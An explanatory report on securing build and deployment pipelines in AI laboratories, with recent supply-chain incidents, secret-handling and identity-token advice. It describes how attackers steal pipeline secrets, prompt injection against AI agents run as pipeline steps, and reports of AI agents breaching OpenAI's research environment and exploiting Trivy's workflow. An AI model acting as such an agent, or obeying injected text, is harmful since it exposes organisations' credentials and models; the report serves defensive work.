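# Securing build and deployment pipelines for machine-learning infrastructure

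## What a pipeline can reach in a machine-learning organisation

A build and deployment pipeline is an automated series of jobs that builds software, tests it or puts it into use. Organisations that write software run pipelines all day. An engineer changes a few lines, and within minutes machines compile the result, run the tests and, if nothing fails, replace the version that customers or colleagues were using. Testing every change automatically and releasing it through a pipeline is known as CI/CD, short for continuous integration and continuous delivery.

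A pipeline runs unattended, so it needs its own passwords and keys. Some only let it read source code, while others let it publish packages under the organisation's name or reconfigure servers. An attacker who controls the pipeline can use all of these credentials. In an organisation that trains AI models, they may give the attacker access to the training clusters, the cloud accounts and the files containing the finished models.

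### One change, from laptop to training cluster

In a hypothetical laboratory, 20 engineers can merge code, which means adding changes to the shared version. Two of them are also organisation owners on GitHub, where the laboratory keeps its code. Owners have the highest rank of account and can change any setting there, including the rules that protect the code from hasty or hostile changes. The laboratory has two pipelines. One runs tests on machines with GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in neural networks. The other deploys to the training cluster, the linked GPU machines on which the laboratory trains its models.

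One of the engineers wants to fix a bug in the code that loads training data. She edits a file on her laptop and uploads the edit to the repository, the shared store of code and its history. She uses her own branch, which leaves everyone else's code unchanged. Then she opens a pull request, a proposed change held open for tests and review before anyone merges it. Opening it is a trigger, an event that starts a pipeline. Other possible triggers are a push of new code, a schedule or a manual request. GitHub calls a pipeline a workflow, and a text file in the repository lists its jobs and the commands each job runs.

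A worker now picks up the test job. This is the machine or container (an isolated environment that shares a machine with others) that runs a pipeline's jobs. Some products call it a runner, an agent or an executor. Some workers are "ephemeral", meaning the system creates each one for a single job and destroys it afterwards. A persistent worker takes many jobs, so files or processes can survive from one job to the next. The laboratory's GPU workers are persistent because GPU machines are expensive and slow to prepare.

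The test needs a sample of training data, so the job needs a secret, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on another system. The secret might be a key that works for years, or a short-lived credential that a system issues for one job and that expires within minutes or hours. GitHub's *Secrets* describes storing secrets with the whole organisation, a single repository, or an environment inside a repository, such as "production". A job receives a secret only if the workflow file names it.

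After the tests pass and a colleague reads the change, the engineer merges it into the deployment branch, the version of the code from which the running system is built. The merge triggers the second pipeline, which packages the code and installs it on the cluster. At the outset, the laboratory does not require multi-party approval, in which at least two people must agree to a change or release before it goes ahead. Nor does the build produce provenance, a signed record of the source, pipeline and inputs used to make the software. Colleagues review each other's work out of habit, any of the 20 can edit any workflow, and any workflow can access both pipelines' secrets.

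### What machine learning adds

GPU jobs are one way a machine-learning organisation's pipeline differs from an online shop's. An online shop can run its tests on generic machines that the hosting service rents out by the minute and then wipes. A laboratory with its own GPUs tends to connect them to the pipeline as its own workers, which sit inside its network, often near the training data. Anyone who gets code to run on such a worker has a foothold inside that network.

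A pipeline can also reach the training cluster, because engineers increasingly configure it through infrastructure as code. They describe servers, networks and permissions in files, and a pipeline applies the files automatically. OpenAI's pipelines enforce the expected configuration on every infrastructure change, usually several times a day, according to its *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). This method improves security because every change is recorded, so others can read it and reverse it. But a pipeline that creates machines, opens network routes and grants permissions needs a credential that allows all three, so merging a text file can amount to giving someone access to the cluster.

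A pipeline's credentials can give access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who copies the weights has, for most purposes, copied the model. They are kept in cloud storage, where any job whose cloud account has permission can read them. Training data is often kept in the same cloud. Many laboratories also have accounts for using other companies' models, and attackers quickly use stolen keys to those accounts. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes an October 2026 attack on LiteLLM, an open-source gateway to many providers' models. The attacker ran jobs written to collect every secret in LiteLLM's pipelines, then went mainly after keys to model providers' accounts. About four and a half hours after uploading a poisoned release, the attacker was trying users' stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to,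 according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

### Whoever changes the job holds its permissions

Anyone who can change what a job runs has, in effect, all of that job's permissions. The worker executes whatever commands it receives, with access to the job's secrets, and has no mechanism for checking whether the organisation wanted those commands run. GitHub's *Encrypted secrets*, a help page archived in 2021, states that anyone with access to edit a workflow file can use and read the secrets in it. GitHub masks secrets in job logs, which prevents accidental disclosure, but it cannot hide them from the job itself because the job needs them to run.

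Editing the workflow file is the obvious way to attack a pipeline, but organisations that guard only that file leave other routes open. *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes three forms of the attack. In the direct form, the attacker changes the pipeline's own configuration. In the indirect form, the attacker changes something the pipeline calls on, such as a build script, a unit test, or a linter (a program that checks code for style and simple mistakes). In the public form, the attacker has no right to write to the repository, and instead sends a pull request from their own copy of the code to a pipeline that runs it without enough safeguards.

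More people can change what a job runs than appear on an organisation's list of administrators. They include everyone who can edit a test, the maintainers of every package the job downloads and, on a persistent worker, anyone whose earlier job left something behind.

In the example laboratory, the cluster's access list may name only two administrators, but any of the 20 engineers can write a workflow that references the deployment secret, so all 20 are administrators in practice. Suppose, for illustration, that each account has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year and that thefts are independent. The chance that at least one account is stolen that year is about 2% for two accounts and 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, for 20.

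### Four threats

**An outsider who can only propose code.** Laboratories that publish open-source software accept pull requests from strangers, and testing a stranger's code means running it. Security researchers used this route to attack PyTorch, the open-source library on which many AI developers build their models. *How We Executed a Critical Supply Chain Attack on PyTorch* (Willison, 2024) summarises how they first corrected a typing error, which made them contributors and let their later pull requests run without manual approval. SecurityWeek reported that they extracted several sets of Amazon cloud keys and a number of GitHub access tokens from PyTorch's own persistent workers. The researchers were demonstrating the vulnerability, so the case shows how far an outsider could reach but provides no damage to measure.

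**An outsider with a stolen employee credential** looks like that employee to every system, and can push branches, start pipelines and approve changes wherever the employee can. In May 2026, malware from a poisoned open-source library infected the devices of two OpenAI employees and took credentials from code repositories they could reach. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the repositories contained the company's application-signing certificates. OpenAI found no sign of misuse, but replaced every credential in the repositories and temporarily restricted its deployment workflows. When a single package can infect many laptops, the theft of two accounts together is much more likely than 1% of 1%, because the thefts are not independent, as the arithmetic above assumes. Multi-party approval relies on such joint thefts being rare.

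An attacker who compromises **a third-party component** needs no account or pull request, because the job downloads the hostile code as part of a library or tool it routinely uses. On March 31, 2026, an OpenAI workflow that signs Mac applications fetched and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used programming library, while the workflow had access to a signing certificate. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that the order of steps in the job probably prevented the malware from obtaining the certificate, but OpenAI replaced it anyway and required all its Mac users to update. Security tools can be compromised in the same way. One week earlier, attackers had published two malicious LiteLLM releases, which stayed up for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces them to Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that the project ran in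 its pipeline, and PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, also blames a token that the compromised scanner exposed.

**A malicious or careless insider.** A malicious employee starts with valid credentials and knows which job has which secret. None of the incidents above involved one, but that is weak evidence of rarity, since a company that caught such a person would have little reason to publish the fact. Carelessness is easier to document. OpenAI attributed the Axios incident to its own misconfigured workflow, which referred to an outside component by a movable label instead of an exact version and set no minimum age for new packages. These mistakes left the workflow exposed to a compromised component.

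The table rates the main controls against these threats. The ratings are judgements based on how each control works. The first three rows agree with MITRE's advice to run unreviewed code on isolated workers without secrets, give pipelines only the permissions they need, and let few people write to internal repositories.

| Control | Outsider who can only propose code | Outsider with a stolen employee credential | Compromised third-party component | Malicious or careless insider |
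|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on who can create, change or start a pipeline | Strong: a stranger's code waits for an employee's consent | Partial: fails if the stolen account has the right | Weak: an authorised person starts the job that fetches it | Partial: fewer insiders have the right |
| Protection of secrets | Strong, if jobs on proposed code carry none | Partial: caps what one account's jobs can take | Partial: the component reads only what its own job holds | Partial: same cap |
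| Isolation of workers | Strong: the code cannot linger or roam the network | Partial: contains the job, not the account | Partial: the component can still read that job's secrets | Partial: contains mistakes better than malice |
| Multi-party approval of merges | Partial: tests often run before anyone approves | Strong against one account, weak against two or an owner's | Weak, unless reviewers examine updates to components | Strong against one person, weak against two |
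| Checks that only approved work is deployed | Weak: the theft happens before deployment | Partial: stops software that bypassed the pipeline | Weak: the component travels inside approved work | Partial: stops a build from someone's laptop |

No single row of the table covers everything, and the column for third-party components has no "strong" rating. Owners are also a weak point. GitHub's administrator override lets an owner or administrator suspend or skip a protection rule, so in the example laboratory two accounts can switch off most of the protections in the first column.

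OWASP, a foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, has a longer catalogue of what goes wrong. The stable version of OWASP's *Top 10 CI/CD Security Risks* dates from October 2022. Its two founders worked at Cider Security, a company that sold pipeline protection and sponsored the project, and they drew on an analysis of hundreds of CI/CD environments, on interviews with experts and on published breaches. One of these was the compromise of the build system at SolarWinds, through which malware spread to as many as 18,000 customers. The ten risks, in plain words and in OWASP's order, are:

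1. too few checks on the way from a code change to a release
2. poor management of accounts and access
3. abuse of the chain of outside packages
4. poisoned pipeline execution, which MITRE's entry also covers
5. pipelines with more access than their jobs need
6. careless handling of credentials
7. insecure settings in the CI/CD systems themselves
8. outside services that nobody oversees
9. no proper check that built software is intact
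10. too little logging

The fifth item on the list is closest to the rule about jobs and permissions. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Insufficient Pipeline-Based Access Controls?* describes workers with excessive access inside and outside the environment where they run, which lets an attacker who runs code in one job move on to other systems. The list is a sound checklist of failings, but it does not measure how often each occurs.

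### What OpenAI described in June 2024

AI developers publish little about their own pipelines, so OpenAI's post of June 5, 2024, is useful despite its age. It describes the research supercomputers on which the company trains its models, and it ranks unreleased weights as the most important asset. OpenAI restricts who can create, access or trigger infrastructure pipelines, to prevent access to the secrets available to the CI/CD service. It also restricts access to the CI/CD workers and requires multi-party approval to merge code to the deployment branch.

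The combination makes sense because each control covers a gap in another. An approval rule for merges does not stop a job from running on a branch before the merge, so OpenAI also limits who can start one. Limits on starting jobs would achieve little if an engineer could log in to a worker and read the secrets of whatever job was running there. OpenAI also has controls beyond the pipelines. Access to the storage that contains weights needs approval from several people and expires unless someone renews it. The research network blocks outgoing traffic except to listed addresses, so a thief with a stolen credential would still have to get the files out. OpenAI says its access rules are meant to reduce the risks of internal misuse and compromised employee accounts.

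An outsider cannot tell from the post how well these measures worked. OpenAI did not state how many approvers a merge needs, whether administrators can skip the rule, or whether its workers are single-use. It reported that an outside firm had carried out a penetration test but did not give the results, and it allowed exceptions with "appropriate compensating controls" where research required them. OpenAI called the description a snapshot but still linked to it in a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025).

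In the summer of 2026, a group of AI agents broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure by chaining together several weaknesses, including credentials leaked online, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. That August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced stronger isolation for any workload that executes untrusted code, including code its own models write, and fewer standing privileges across the research environment. It acknowledged that these changes came at great cost and delayed frontier research, and that a significant number of workloads were still on hold until they met the new standard.

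## Limiting who can create, change or start a pipeline

Most organisations have to set up limits like OpenAI's deliberately, because on the common services, permission to write code has long included permission to write and start a pipeline.

### Why a new branch is enough

On GitHub, the workflow file is stored in the repository with the code, so every branch has its own copy. GitHub has traditionally run the copy in the commit (a saved set of changes) that triggered the run. As GitHub (2026) explained when it introduced a remedy that June, an attacker with access to a repository could alter the file to run malicious code.

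Suppose a thief steals the token of one of the example laboratory's 20 engineers and wants the secret used to deploy to the training cluster. The thief doesn't need to touch the deployment branch, and can instead create a new branch with a workflow that names the secret and starts on every push. The job runs as soon as the thief pushes the branch. No colleague reviews it first, because review begins with a request to merge and the thief never makes one. According to the cloud-security company Wiz, such a workflow can read any repository, organisation or environment secret it names. An organisation can partly prevent this by releasing an environment's secrets only to jobs on specified branches.

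In autumn 2026 an attacker used this method in a campaign that Wiz named Gheist. Wiz recovered more than 13,500 planted branches from over 850 compromised accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026). The attacker's tool tried each stolen token on every repository it could open. The planted workflow printed secrets into the job's log in an altered form that GitHub's masking did not recognise. The tool then downloaded the log through GitHub's own interface, so a security team watching for connections to unfamiliar servers would have seen nothing. Some of the tokens came from earlier compromises, such as the March attack on the Trivy scanner, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens*.

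### Scripts, tests and strangers' text

In indirect poisoned pipeline execution, the attacker changes something the workflow file calls instead of the file itself. The laboratory's test workflow might consist of two commands, one to install packages and one to run the tests. If somebody adds hostile code to a test file, that code runs with all of the workflow's access, even though neither command has changed. To prevent this by guarding files, the laboratory would have to protect every file that a privileged job executes, which can be most of the repository. It is usually easier to keep secrets away from jobs that run so much editable code.

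An attacker may be able to run commands in a pipeline without changing any file. Many workflows process text that outsiders supply, such as the title of a bug report or a comment on a pull request. If a workflow inserts that text into a command, the worker can execute part of it. In 2026 attackers used such an injection to start the release pipeline of elementary-data, an open-source Python package for monitoring data. Trend Micro reports that the project's pipeline then built, signed and published a malicious package. The signature was genuine, so checking it would have shown only that the project's pipeline had built the package.

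Jobs can also pass harmful files to one another through a cache, which stores downloaded packages and intermediate files to save time on the next run. GitHub used to let even jobs that strangers could trigger write to the cache of the default branch, the repository's main line of code. A trusted job would later load whatever those jobs had saved. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that jobs strangers could trigger could no longer write to that cache.

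### Two triggers for the same pull request

Outside contributors usually propose changes from a fork, which is their own copy of the repository. GitHub has two triggers for workflows that respond to proposed changes, and they differ in what the job can access.

| | `pull_request` from a fork | `pull_request_target` |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the workflow definition | The proposed change, provisionally merged with the existing code | The default branch |
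| Code that the job runs | The stranger's | The repository's own, unless the workflow fetches the stranger's |
| Access to secrets | None | Every secret the workflow names |
| Right to change the repository | None | Possible, depending on the workflow's permissions |
| Suitable work | Building and testing a proposal | Adding labels or comments |
| Default in public repositories | Runs, after approval for first-time contributors | Blocked from December 2, 2026, unless a policy allows it |

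The limits on `pull_request` apply to pull requests from forks. When an engineer opens one from a branch inside the repository, the job runs with the usual secrets, because GitHub treats anyone who can create such a branch as trusted.

A workflow that uses `pull_request_target` becomes dangerous when a team uses it to test pull requests as well as label them, because it then downloads a stranger's code and runs it with the repository's secrets. Security researchers call this a "pwn request", after hackers' slang for taking control of a machine, and GitHub (2026) describes it as the root cause of multiple supply-chain incidents. In *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, Robinson (2026) warned on March 1 of an autonomous campaign that was already finding and exploiting such mistakes.

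GitHub has tightened its defaults several times since late 2025. *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) attributes these changes to several large supply-chain attacks. An early change affected environments that release their secrets only to certain branches. GitHub used to decide whether a pull request qualified by checking the branch it came from, whose name the proposer chooses. It now checks the default branch for `pull_request_target` jobs and the provisional merge for `pull_request` jobs, according to *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (GitHub, 2025).

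In June 2026 GitHub released version 7 of checkout, the component that most workflows use to fetch code. It blocks the common forms of pwn request unless the workflow explicitly allows them. This protection covers only code fetched through checkout, so a workflow can still download a stranger's code with a separate command.

GitHub then added the refusal to older supported versions of checkout. The security company Socket noted that workflows using a general label such as "v4" would receive it automatically. Workflows fixed to an exact version need someone to update them. Movable labels can therefore deliver security fixes, although one also let a poisoned component into a signing job in OpenAI's Axios incident. Exact versions remain the safer choice for a job with valuable secrets, provided that someone updates them regularly.

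The largest change is the default block on `pull_request_target`. GitHub moved it from November 2 to December 2, 2026, with two two-hour trials in November so that maintainers could see which workflows would fail. According to GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), the block covers only public repositories, so a laboratory that works mainly in private ones has to write its own rule.

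### What an organisation can restrict

**Approval before outsiders' jobs run.** Since 2021 GitHub has required a collaborator with write access to approve workflow runs from first-time contributors (GitHub, 2021). This stops a stranger whose first pull request is hostile, but not one who contributes something harmless first, as the researchers who attacked PyTorch did by fixing a typo. An organisation whose build workers sit inside its own network can require approval for every outsider's pull request, regardless of past contributions.

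Since July 28, 2026, GitHub has also held any workflow run in a public repository that it identifies as potentially malicious, even if the person who started the run has write access. A collaborator with write access must release the run through a logged-in web session (GitHub, 2026), so a thief who has only a token cannot release it. The repository's owners still have to decide who may approve a run and what that person must check first (TechRepublic, *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*, 2026). The hold protects the repository only if the approver reads the change before releasing the run.

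**Rules on who and what can start a job.** GitHub introduced workflow execution protections in June 2026. *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) describes them as separating write access from the ability to run workflows. Administrators list the people, roles, automated accounts and events that may trigger workflows. GitHub (2026) gives the example of an organisation that lets only maintainers start sensitive releases by hand and forbids `pull_request_target` altogether.

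Such rules work best when few people need to start the job. In the example laboratory, two or three people could be allowed to start a deployment manually. But all 20 engineers need their tests to run whenever they push code, so all 20 must stay on the list for that event, and a thief with any of their tokens passes the check. Restricting manual starts also achieves little if a job that starts on a push can use the same secret.

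**Named owners for pipeline files.** GitHub and GitLab let an organisation name the people who must approve changes to particular files. The laboratory could require its two administrators to approve any change to the workflow folder. It should also require their approval for changes to the file that names the owners, since otherwise anyone could remove the requirement. Because the rule applies when someone asks to merge, it keeps a bad workflow out of the deployment branch but does not stop one from running on a branch that nobody intends to merge, as in Gheist. It also does not cover test scripts elsewhere in the repository.

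If the file that defines a deployment is in a separate repository that only a few people can write to, other engineers can't alter it by creating a branch of the main code. GitHub's version of this is a workflow that an organisation requires to succeed before anyone can merge. *Requiring workflows with rulesets now supports the pull_request_target trigger* (2023) lists the triggers that can start one. A required workflow guarantees that a check runs, but engineers can still add and run other workflows. GitLab goes further and lets a project take its whole pipeline definition from another project. Even then, the scripts and tests that the definition calls usually remain in the main repository.

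**Secrets tied to a branch or to who or what started the pipeline.** GitLab can limit a secret to pipelines on protected branches, which only chosen people may push to or merge into. A pipeline definition altered on a new branch then runs without the secret. When a stranger opens a merge request (GitLab's term for a pull request) from a fork, the pipeline normally runs in the stranger's own project, and it runs in the original project only if a member starts it there. Buildkite, another CI/CD service, lets an organisation restrict a secret to one pipeline and narrow it further by branch, by the person who created the build or by what started it (Buildkite, 2026). The branch condition is the most useful of these against a stolen account, because a thief using an approved creator's account also meets the creator condition.

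### GhostAction and the approval hold

Real attacks offer some evidence of how well approval works. In the GhostAction series, attackers use stolen developer credentials to plant workflows that send secrets to their own server. The first attack came in September 2025, before GitHub began holding suspicious runs for approval. The attackers disguised the workflow as a security check. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, counted 327 affected users, 817 affected repositories and 3,325 stolen secrets.

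The attacks resumed in August and September 2026, while the hold was in force, and affected 772 repositories. GitHub's approval controls stopped most of the attempts, but attackers still extracted 26 secrets from 13 repositories, according to ENTER.CO's *Hackers robaron accesos de GitHub y apuntaron a claves de OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on GitGuardian's findings.

Stolen secrets fell from 3,325 in the 2025 wave to 26 in the 2026 wave, across a similar number of repositories, which suggests that an approval gate can stop most of a crude campaign. It is unclear how much of the fall the gate caused, because the two waves also differed in other ways. In 92 cases, the 2026 attackers redirected workflows left over from 2025 to a new server, and some owners may have replaced the secrets in the meantime.

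GitHub has published neither the criteria for the hold nor any figure for legitimate runs stopped by mistake, as ilsoftware.it's *GitHub blocca Actions sospette con nuovo sistema di approvazione manuale* observed. This makes it harder for outsiders to judge how well the hold works. A controlled test of it would need similar repositories under attack at the same time, some with the hold and some without.

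Gheist comes closer to that, because one attacker used the same tool in the same weeks on public repositories, where the hold applies, and on private ones, where it does not. Infosecurity Magazine reported that every public run that Wiz examined stayed on hold, while runs in private repositories completed. This is better evidence that the hold works, at least against an attack as easy to recognise as Gheist, which named its branches and workflow files in a fixed pattern. The lack of a hold on private repositories is the limit that matters most to an AI laboratory, because its training code and deployment secrets are likely to be there.

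### October and November 2026

In the next, much larger GhostAction wave, on October 8 and 9, attackers used about 1,900 hijacked accounts to plant workflows in more than 30,000 repositories and tried to extract 3,174 secrets. ENTER.CO reports GitGuardian's caution that nobody knows how many they obtained. The attackers wanted cloud credentials and keys to AI providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Their workflow also searched each repository's entire history, where a key can remain long after someone deletes it from the current code.

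Socket confirmed that the workflow had run in some of the affected repositories. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos*, Socket had seen no resulting malicious packages on PyPI or crates.io, the Rust package index, by the time of its report. GitHub began blocking this particular workflow on October 9, and GitGuardian found that further waves on October 10 and 12 extracted nothing.

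Old permissions increased the damage. One hijacked account had write access to a project owned by Uber because the account's holder was the project's original author, and the attackers also reached repositories that had been inactive for a decade. An organisation can reduce this risk with little effort by withdrawing write access from people who no longer need it.

On November 10 a campaign called wfx-loot began, probably the work of a different attacker. The security company Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts that opened pull requests in 61,764 repositories, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026). The attacker used these pull requests, harmless in themselves, to test whether a token could write to the repository. Confirmed thefts were far fewer. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that the malicious script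 ran and sent out credentials in 1,835 repositories. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* gives a later count of about 1,970 cases.

The first count is about 3% of the repositories probed. The attacker sent the script only where the token had enough permissions and the repository's settings allowed it to run, so the other 97% did not necessarily resist an attack. The true number of thefts may be higher, since researchers could count only publicly visible cases.

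The script was added to an existing workflow, placed in a new workflow on a temporary branch, or set to run when packages were installed from npm, the main index of JavaScript packages. Named owners for the workflow folder would not catch the npm method, which doesn't change the folder, or the temporary branch, which is never merged.

The confirmed runs took place in public repositories, more than three months after GitHub introduced its hold there. Outsiders don't know the hold's criteria, so they can only guess why it did not stop the runs. A small addition to a familiar workflow may look less suspicious than a new file. wfx-loot shows the risk of relying on a control that blocks runs only when it detects an attack.

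Cybernews reported that the security company StepSecurity traced some of the stolen tokens to the GitHub app of Fly.io, a hosting company, rather than to anyone's laptop. When a developer connects the app, GitHub issues it a token that lets it act as that developer. A laboratory's list of who can start its pipelines is therefore incomplete unless it includes the outside applications that its engineers have connected.

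Victims of wfx-loot have to replace the stolen secrets and also find and undo what the script did in each cloud account. The script changed permissions in Amazon's cloud so that any Amazon cloud account could use them, and it registered new trusted identities in Microsoft's. Help Net Security warns that both changes remain after every secret is replaced. Short-lived credentials do not solve this problem, because the altered cloud account will issue new ones to the attacker.

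The original stolen GitHub credential also has to be revoked. According to Help Net Security, the wfx-loot attacker hit accounts from GhostAction's October wave at a markedly higher rate than others, and in over 100 repositories put the script into workflow files that GhostAction had left behind. By October 5, owners had cleaned up only 124 of the 772 repositories affected in August and September.

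### AI agents as pipeline steps

A pipeline can run an AI agent as one of its steps. Teams use agents to sort bug reports, review pull requests and suggest fixes, and GitHub made a feature called Agentic Workflows generally available on October 28, 2026. Many of these tasks require the agent to read text written by strangers. A language model receives its instructions and that text in the same form and cannot reliably tell them apart, so a bug report can contain sentences that redirect the agent. This attack is called prompt injection.

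The attack on elementary-data worked by injecting outside input into a workflow that could start a release. An agent in that position is harder to protect than a script. A programmer can fix a script by passing the outside input strictly as data, so that the worker never executes it, but no equally reliable fix exists for a model, because its task is to interpret the input.

Requiring approval for outsiders' code does not help when a bug report starts the workflow, because no outside code is involved. Lists of users permitted to trigger workflows can also fail if they include automated accounts. GitHub lets administrators list accounts such as its Copilot assistant, and an outsider who can steer a listed agent may be able to start pipelines through it.

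It is safest to assume that a stranger can control any agent that reads the stranger's text. The pipeline step that runs such an agent should have no secrets and no write access. In the example laboratory, an agent that sorts bug reports would run in a job with read-only access and return a single word. A second job, with no model in it, would apply that word as a label only if it was on a fixed list. A hostile bug report could then do no more to the repository than cause the wrong label to be applied.

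The agent needs access to its model, normally through a key to a provider's account. The laboratory can keep that key in a separate relay service, so that the job never holds it, or issue a key that has a low spending limit and gives access to nothing else. An agent that writes fixes should also have no right to push code. It can save its proposed change as a file, and an engineer can read the file and open the pull request.

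## Keeping secrets away from jobs that do not need them

In March 2026, the job that scanned LiteLLM's code for vulnerabilities had access to more than 230 secrets, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. The secrets included the password for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, GitHub tokens, and keys to several clouds and many AI providers. The scan needed none of these to read the code. Restricting who could start the job would not have protected them from a poisoned scanner, because authorised people routinely started the scan.

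### How a secret reaches a job

A pipeline service stores each secret encrypted. When a job that uses the secret starts, the service decrypts the secret and sends it to the worker. The program that manages the job there, which GitHub calls the runner, keeps the secret in memory and usually passes it to the job's commands as an environment variable, a named value that a running program can read. Any program that those commands start normally inherits the same variables, so a test that imports 50 packages lets all 50 read them.

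Masking only replaces the secret's exact text with asterisks in the job's log. Code that has read the secret can still send it over the network, or print it in an altered form, as the Gheist workflow did. Masking worked as designed in LiteLLM's pipeline, where the log that Boost Security examined showed the names of the 230 variables but none of their values. A hostile program in the job could still have read every value.

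Some teams give a secret only to the step that needs it, such as the upload at the end of a release. This prevents accidents but gives weak protection against malware. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) reports that the code planted in Trivy's components searched the runner's memory. It could therefore also collect secrets meant for other steps of the same job. It is safer to assume that all code in a job can read all of the job's secrets, and to put testing, scanning and publishing in separate jobs.

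### Where to store a secret

The example laboratory began with the deployment secret available to any workflow on any branch. GitHub offers narrower choices.

| Where the laboratory stores the secret | Jobs that can obtain it | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Any job on any branch of the repositories that the secret covers | Read-only access to a shared package store |
| One repository | Any job on any branch of that repository | Keys to test services with no valuable data |
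| An environment limited to the deployment branch | Jobs that name the environment and run from that branch | Deployment and publishing |
| An environment of that kind, used by a single job | That job alone, until someone merges a workflow change that adds another | The credential for the training cluster |

A restricted environment stops the new-branch method used in Gheist. An attacker has to get a change merged first, and an approval rule can block that merge.

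An automated account at Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, had a token that worked across the whole organisation. At least 33 workflows used it, according to Snyk, a software-security company. An attacker who could read the token in the least protected of those workflows gained the access that all of them needed.

GitLab stores pipeline variables for a project, a group of projects or a whole installation. GitLab's *Pipeline security* warns that people with access to the settings can read any value not marked as hidden, and recommends keeping sensitive data in a secrets manager, a separate service that stores secrets and provides them on request. A job still has to prove to the secrets manager that it is entitled to a secret, and if the proof is a permanent token, a thief can steal that token instead. LiteLLM's scanning job had tokens for two secrets managers among its 230 variables.

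### Replacing stored keys with identity tokens

A job can prove what it is without storing a key. The usual method is OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service vouch for an identity to another. In the example laboratory, GitHub would vouch for the deployment job to the cloud provider that hosts the training cluster:

1. A cloud administrator registers GitHub as a trusted source of identity statements and creates a role, a set of permissions that a job can borrow. The administrator also writes a trust rule that specifies which jobs may borrow it.
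2. The deployment job starts and requests an identity token from GitHub. Its workflow file must give it permission to make this request.
3. GitHub writes a statement of the job's repository, branch and environment, along with the intended recipient and an expiry time a few minutes away. It signs the statement with a private key.
4. The job sends the signed statement to the cloud provider.
5. The provider checks the signature with GitHub's public key, checks the recipient and the expiry time, and compares the other fields with the trust rule.
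6. If they match, the provider returns a short-lived credential with the role's permissions. Amazon's default lifetime is one hour.

Hostile code in a test job cannot pass the job off as a deployment, because GitHub fills in the fields of the job's identity token and any change would invalidate the token's signature. The pipeline's settings also contain no permanent cloud key for an attacker to copy.

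The protection depends on the trust rule. Suppose the laboratory's GitHub organisation is called example-lab and its code is in a repository called training. Two possible rules for the role that deploys to the cluster are:

| Field in GitHub's statement | Rule that is too broad | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | GitHub's token service | GitHub's token service |
| Intended recipient | The cloud provider | The cloud provider |
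| Repository | Anything in example-lab | example-lab/training |
| Environment | Not checked | production |
| **Jobs that can deploy** | **Any job on any branch of any repository in the organisation** | **Jobs in the production environment, which GitHub limits to the deployment branch** |

Under the broad rule, a thief who has one engineer's token can push a branch with a workflow that requests an identity token. The identity token will correctly identify the job as belonging to example-lab, so the provider will return a credential for the cluster. The cluster would be as exposed as it was before the laboratory removed its stored key. A rule that checked only the issuer and the recipient would be worse, because GitHub signs identity tokens for all its customers and a job from a stranger's repository would pass.

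The rule that decides which jobs can deploy must check both the repository and the environment. If a GitHub job names an environment that does not exist, GitHub creates it without any protection. If the rule accepted an environment called "production" in any of the organisation's repositories, an engineer could create an unprotected one in another repository and deploy from it.

The branch restriction is in GitHub's environment settings, not in the cloud. Many trust rules check one combined field, called the subject, and GitHub by default leaves the branch out of this field when a job uses an environment. If a repository administrator opens the production environment to all branches, jobs on any branch can therefore access the cluster, and the cloud account's records will show no change to the trust rule.

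The role should also have only the permissions the job needs. The laboratory's deployment job installs code on the cluster, so it does not need to read finished model weights. The test job can have a separate role with read access only to the sample of training data.

### Trusted publishing

Package registries use the same exchange under the name trusted publishing. A project's maintainer tells PyPI which repository, workflow file and, optionally, environment may publish the package. The release job sends its signed statement, and PyPI returns a token, valid for about 15 minutes, for uploading that package.

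The older method stores a permanent upload token in the pipeline's settings. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) points out that a thief can use such a token much later, even if the project never noticed the theft. It recommends trusted publishing with a GitHub environment that requires a person to review each release. Trusted publishing also lets PyPI attach a record of where a release came from, so users can notice a release that arrived by an unusual route.

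Existing upload tokens keep working after a project adopts trusted publishing, so the maintainers also have to revoke them. The December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a maker of open-source image-recognition software, involved both trusted publishing and an upload token. According to PyPI, the attackers compromised the project's GitHub workflows first and then its token.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

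The March 2026 attack began with a flaw that had been in Trivy's repository since October 2025. One workflow used the `pull_request_target` trigger unsafely, and a Boost Security tool had flagged the problem in November, according to Snyk. On February 28, an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited the workflow and stole Aqua Security's organisation-wide token.

Aqua Security replaced its credentials over a few days after the theft became public on March 1, but it did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. An attacker with a token that still worked could have copied the new secrets as they appeared. According to GitHub's advisory, this is probably how the attacker regained access.

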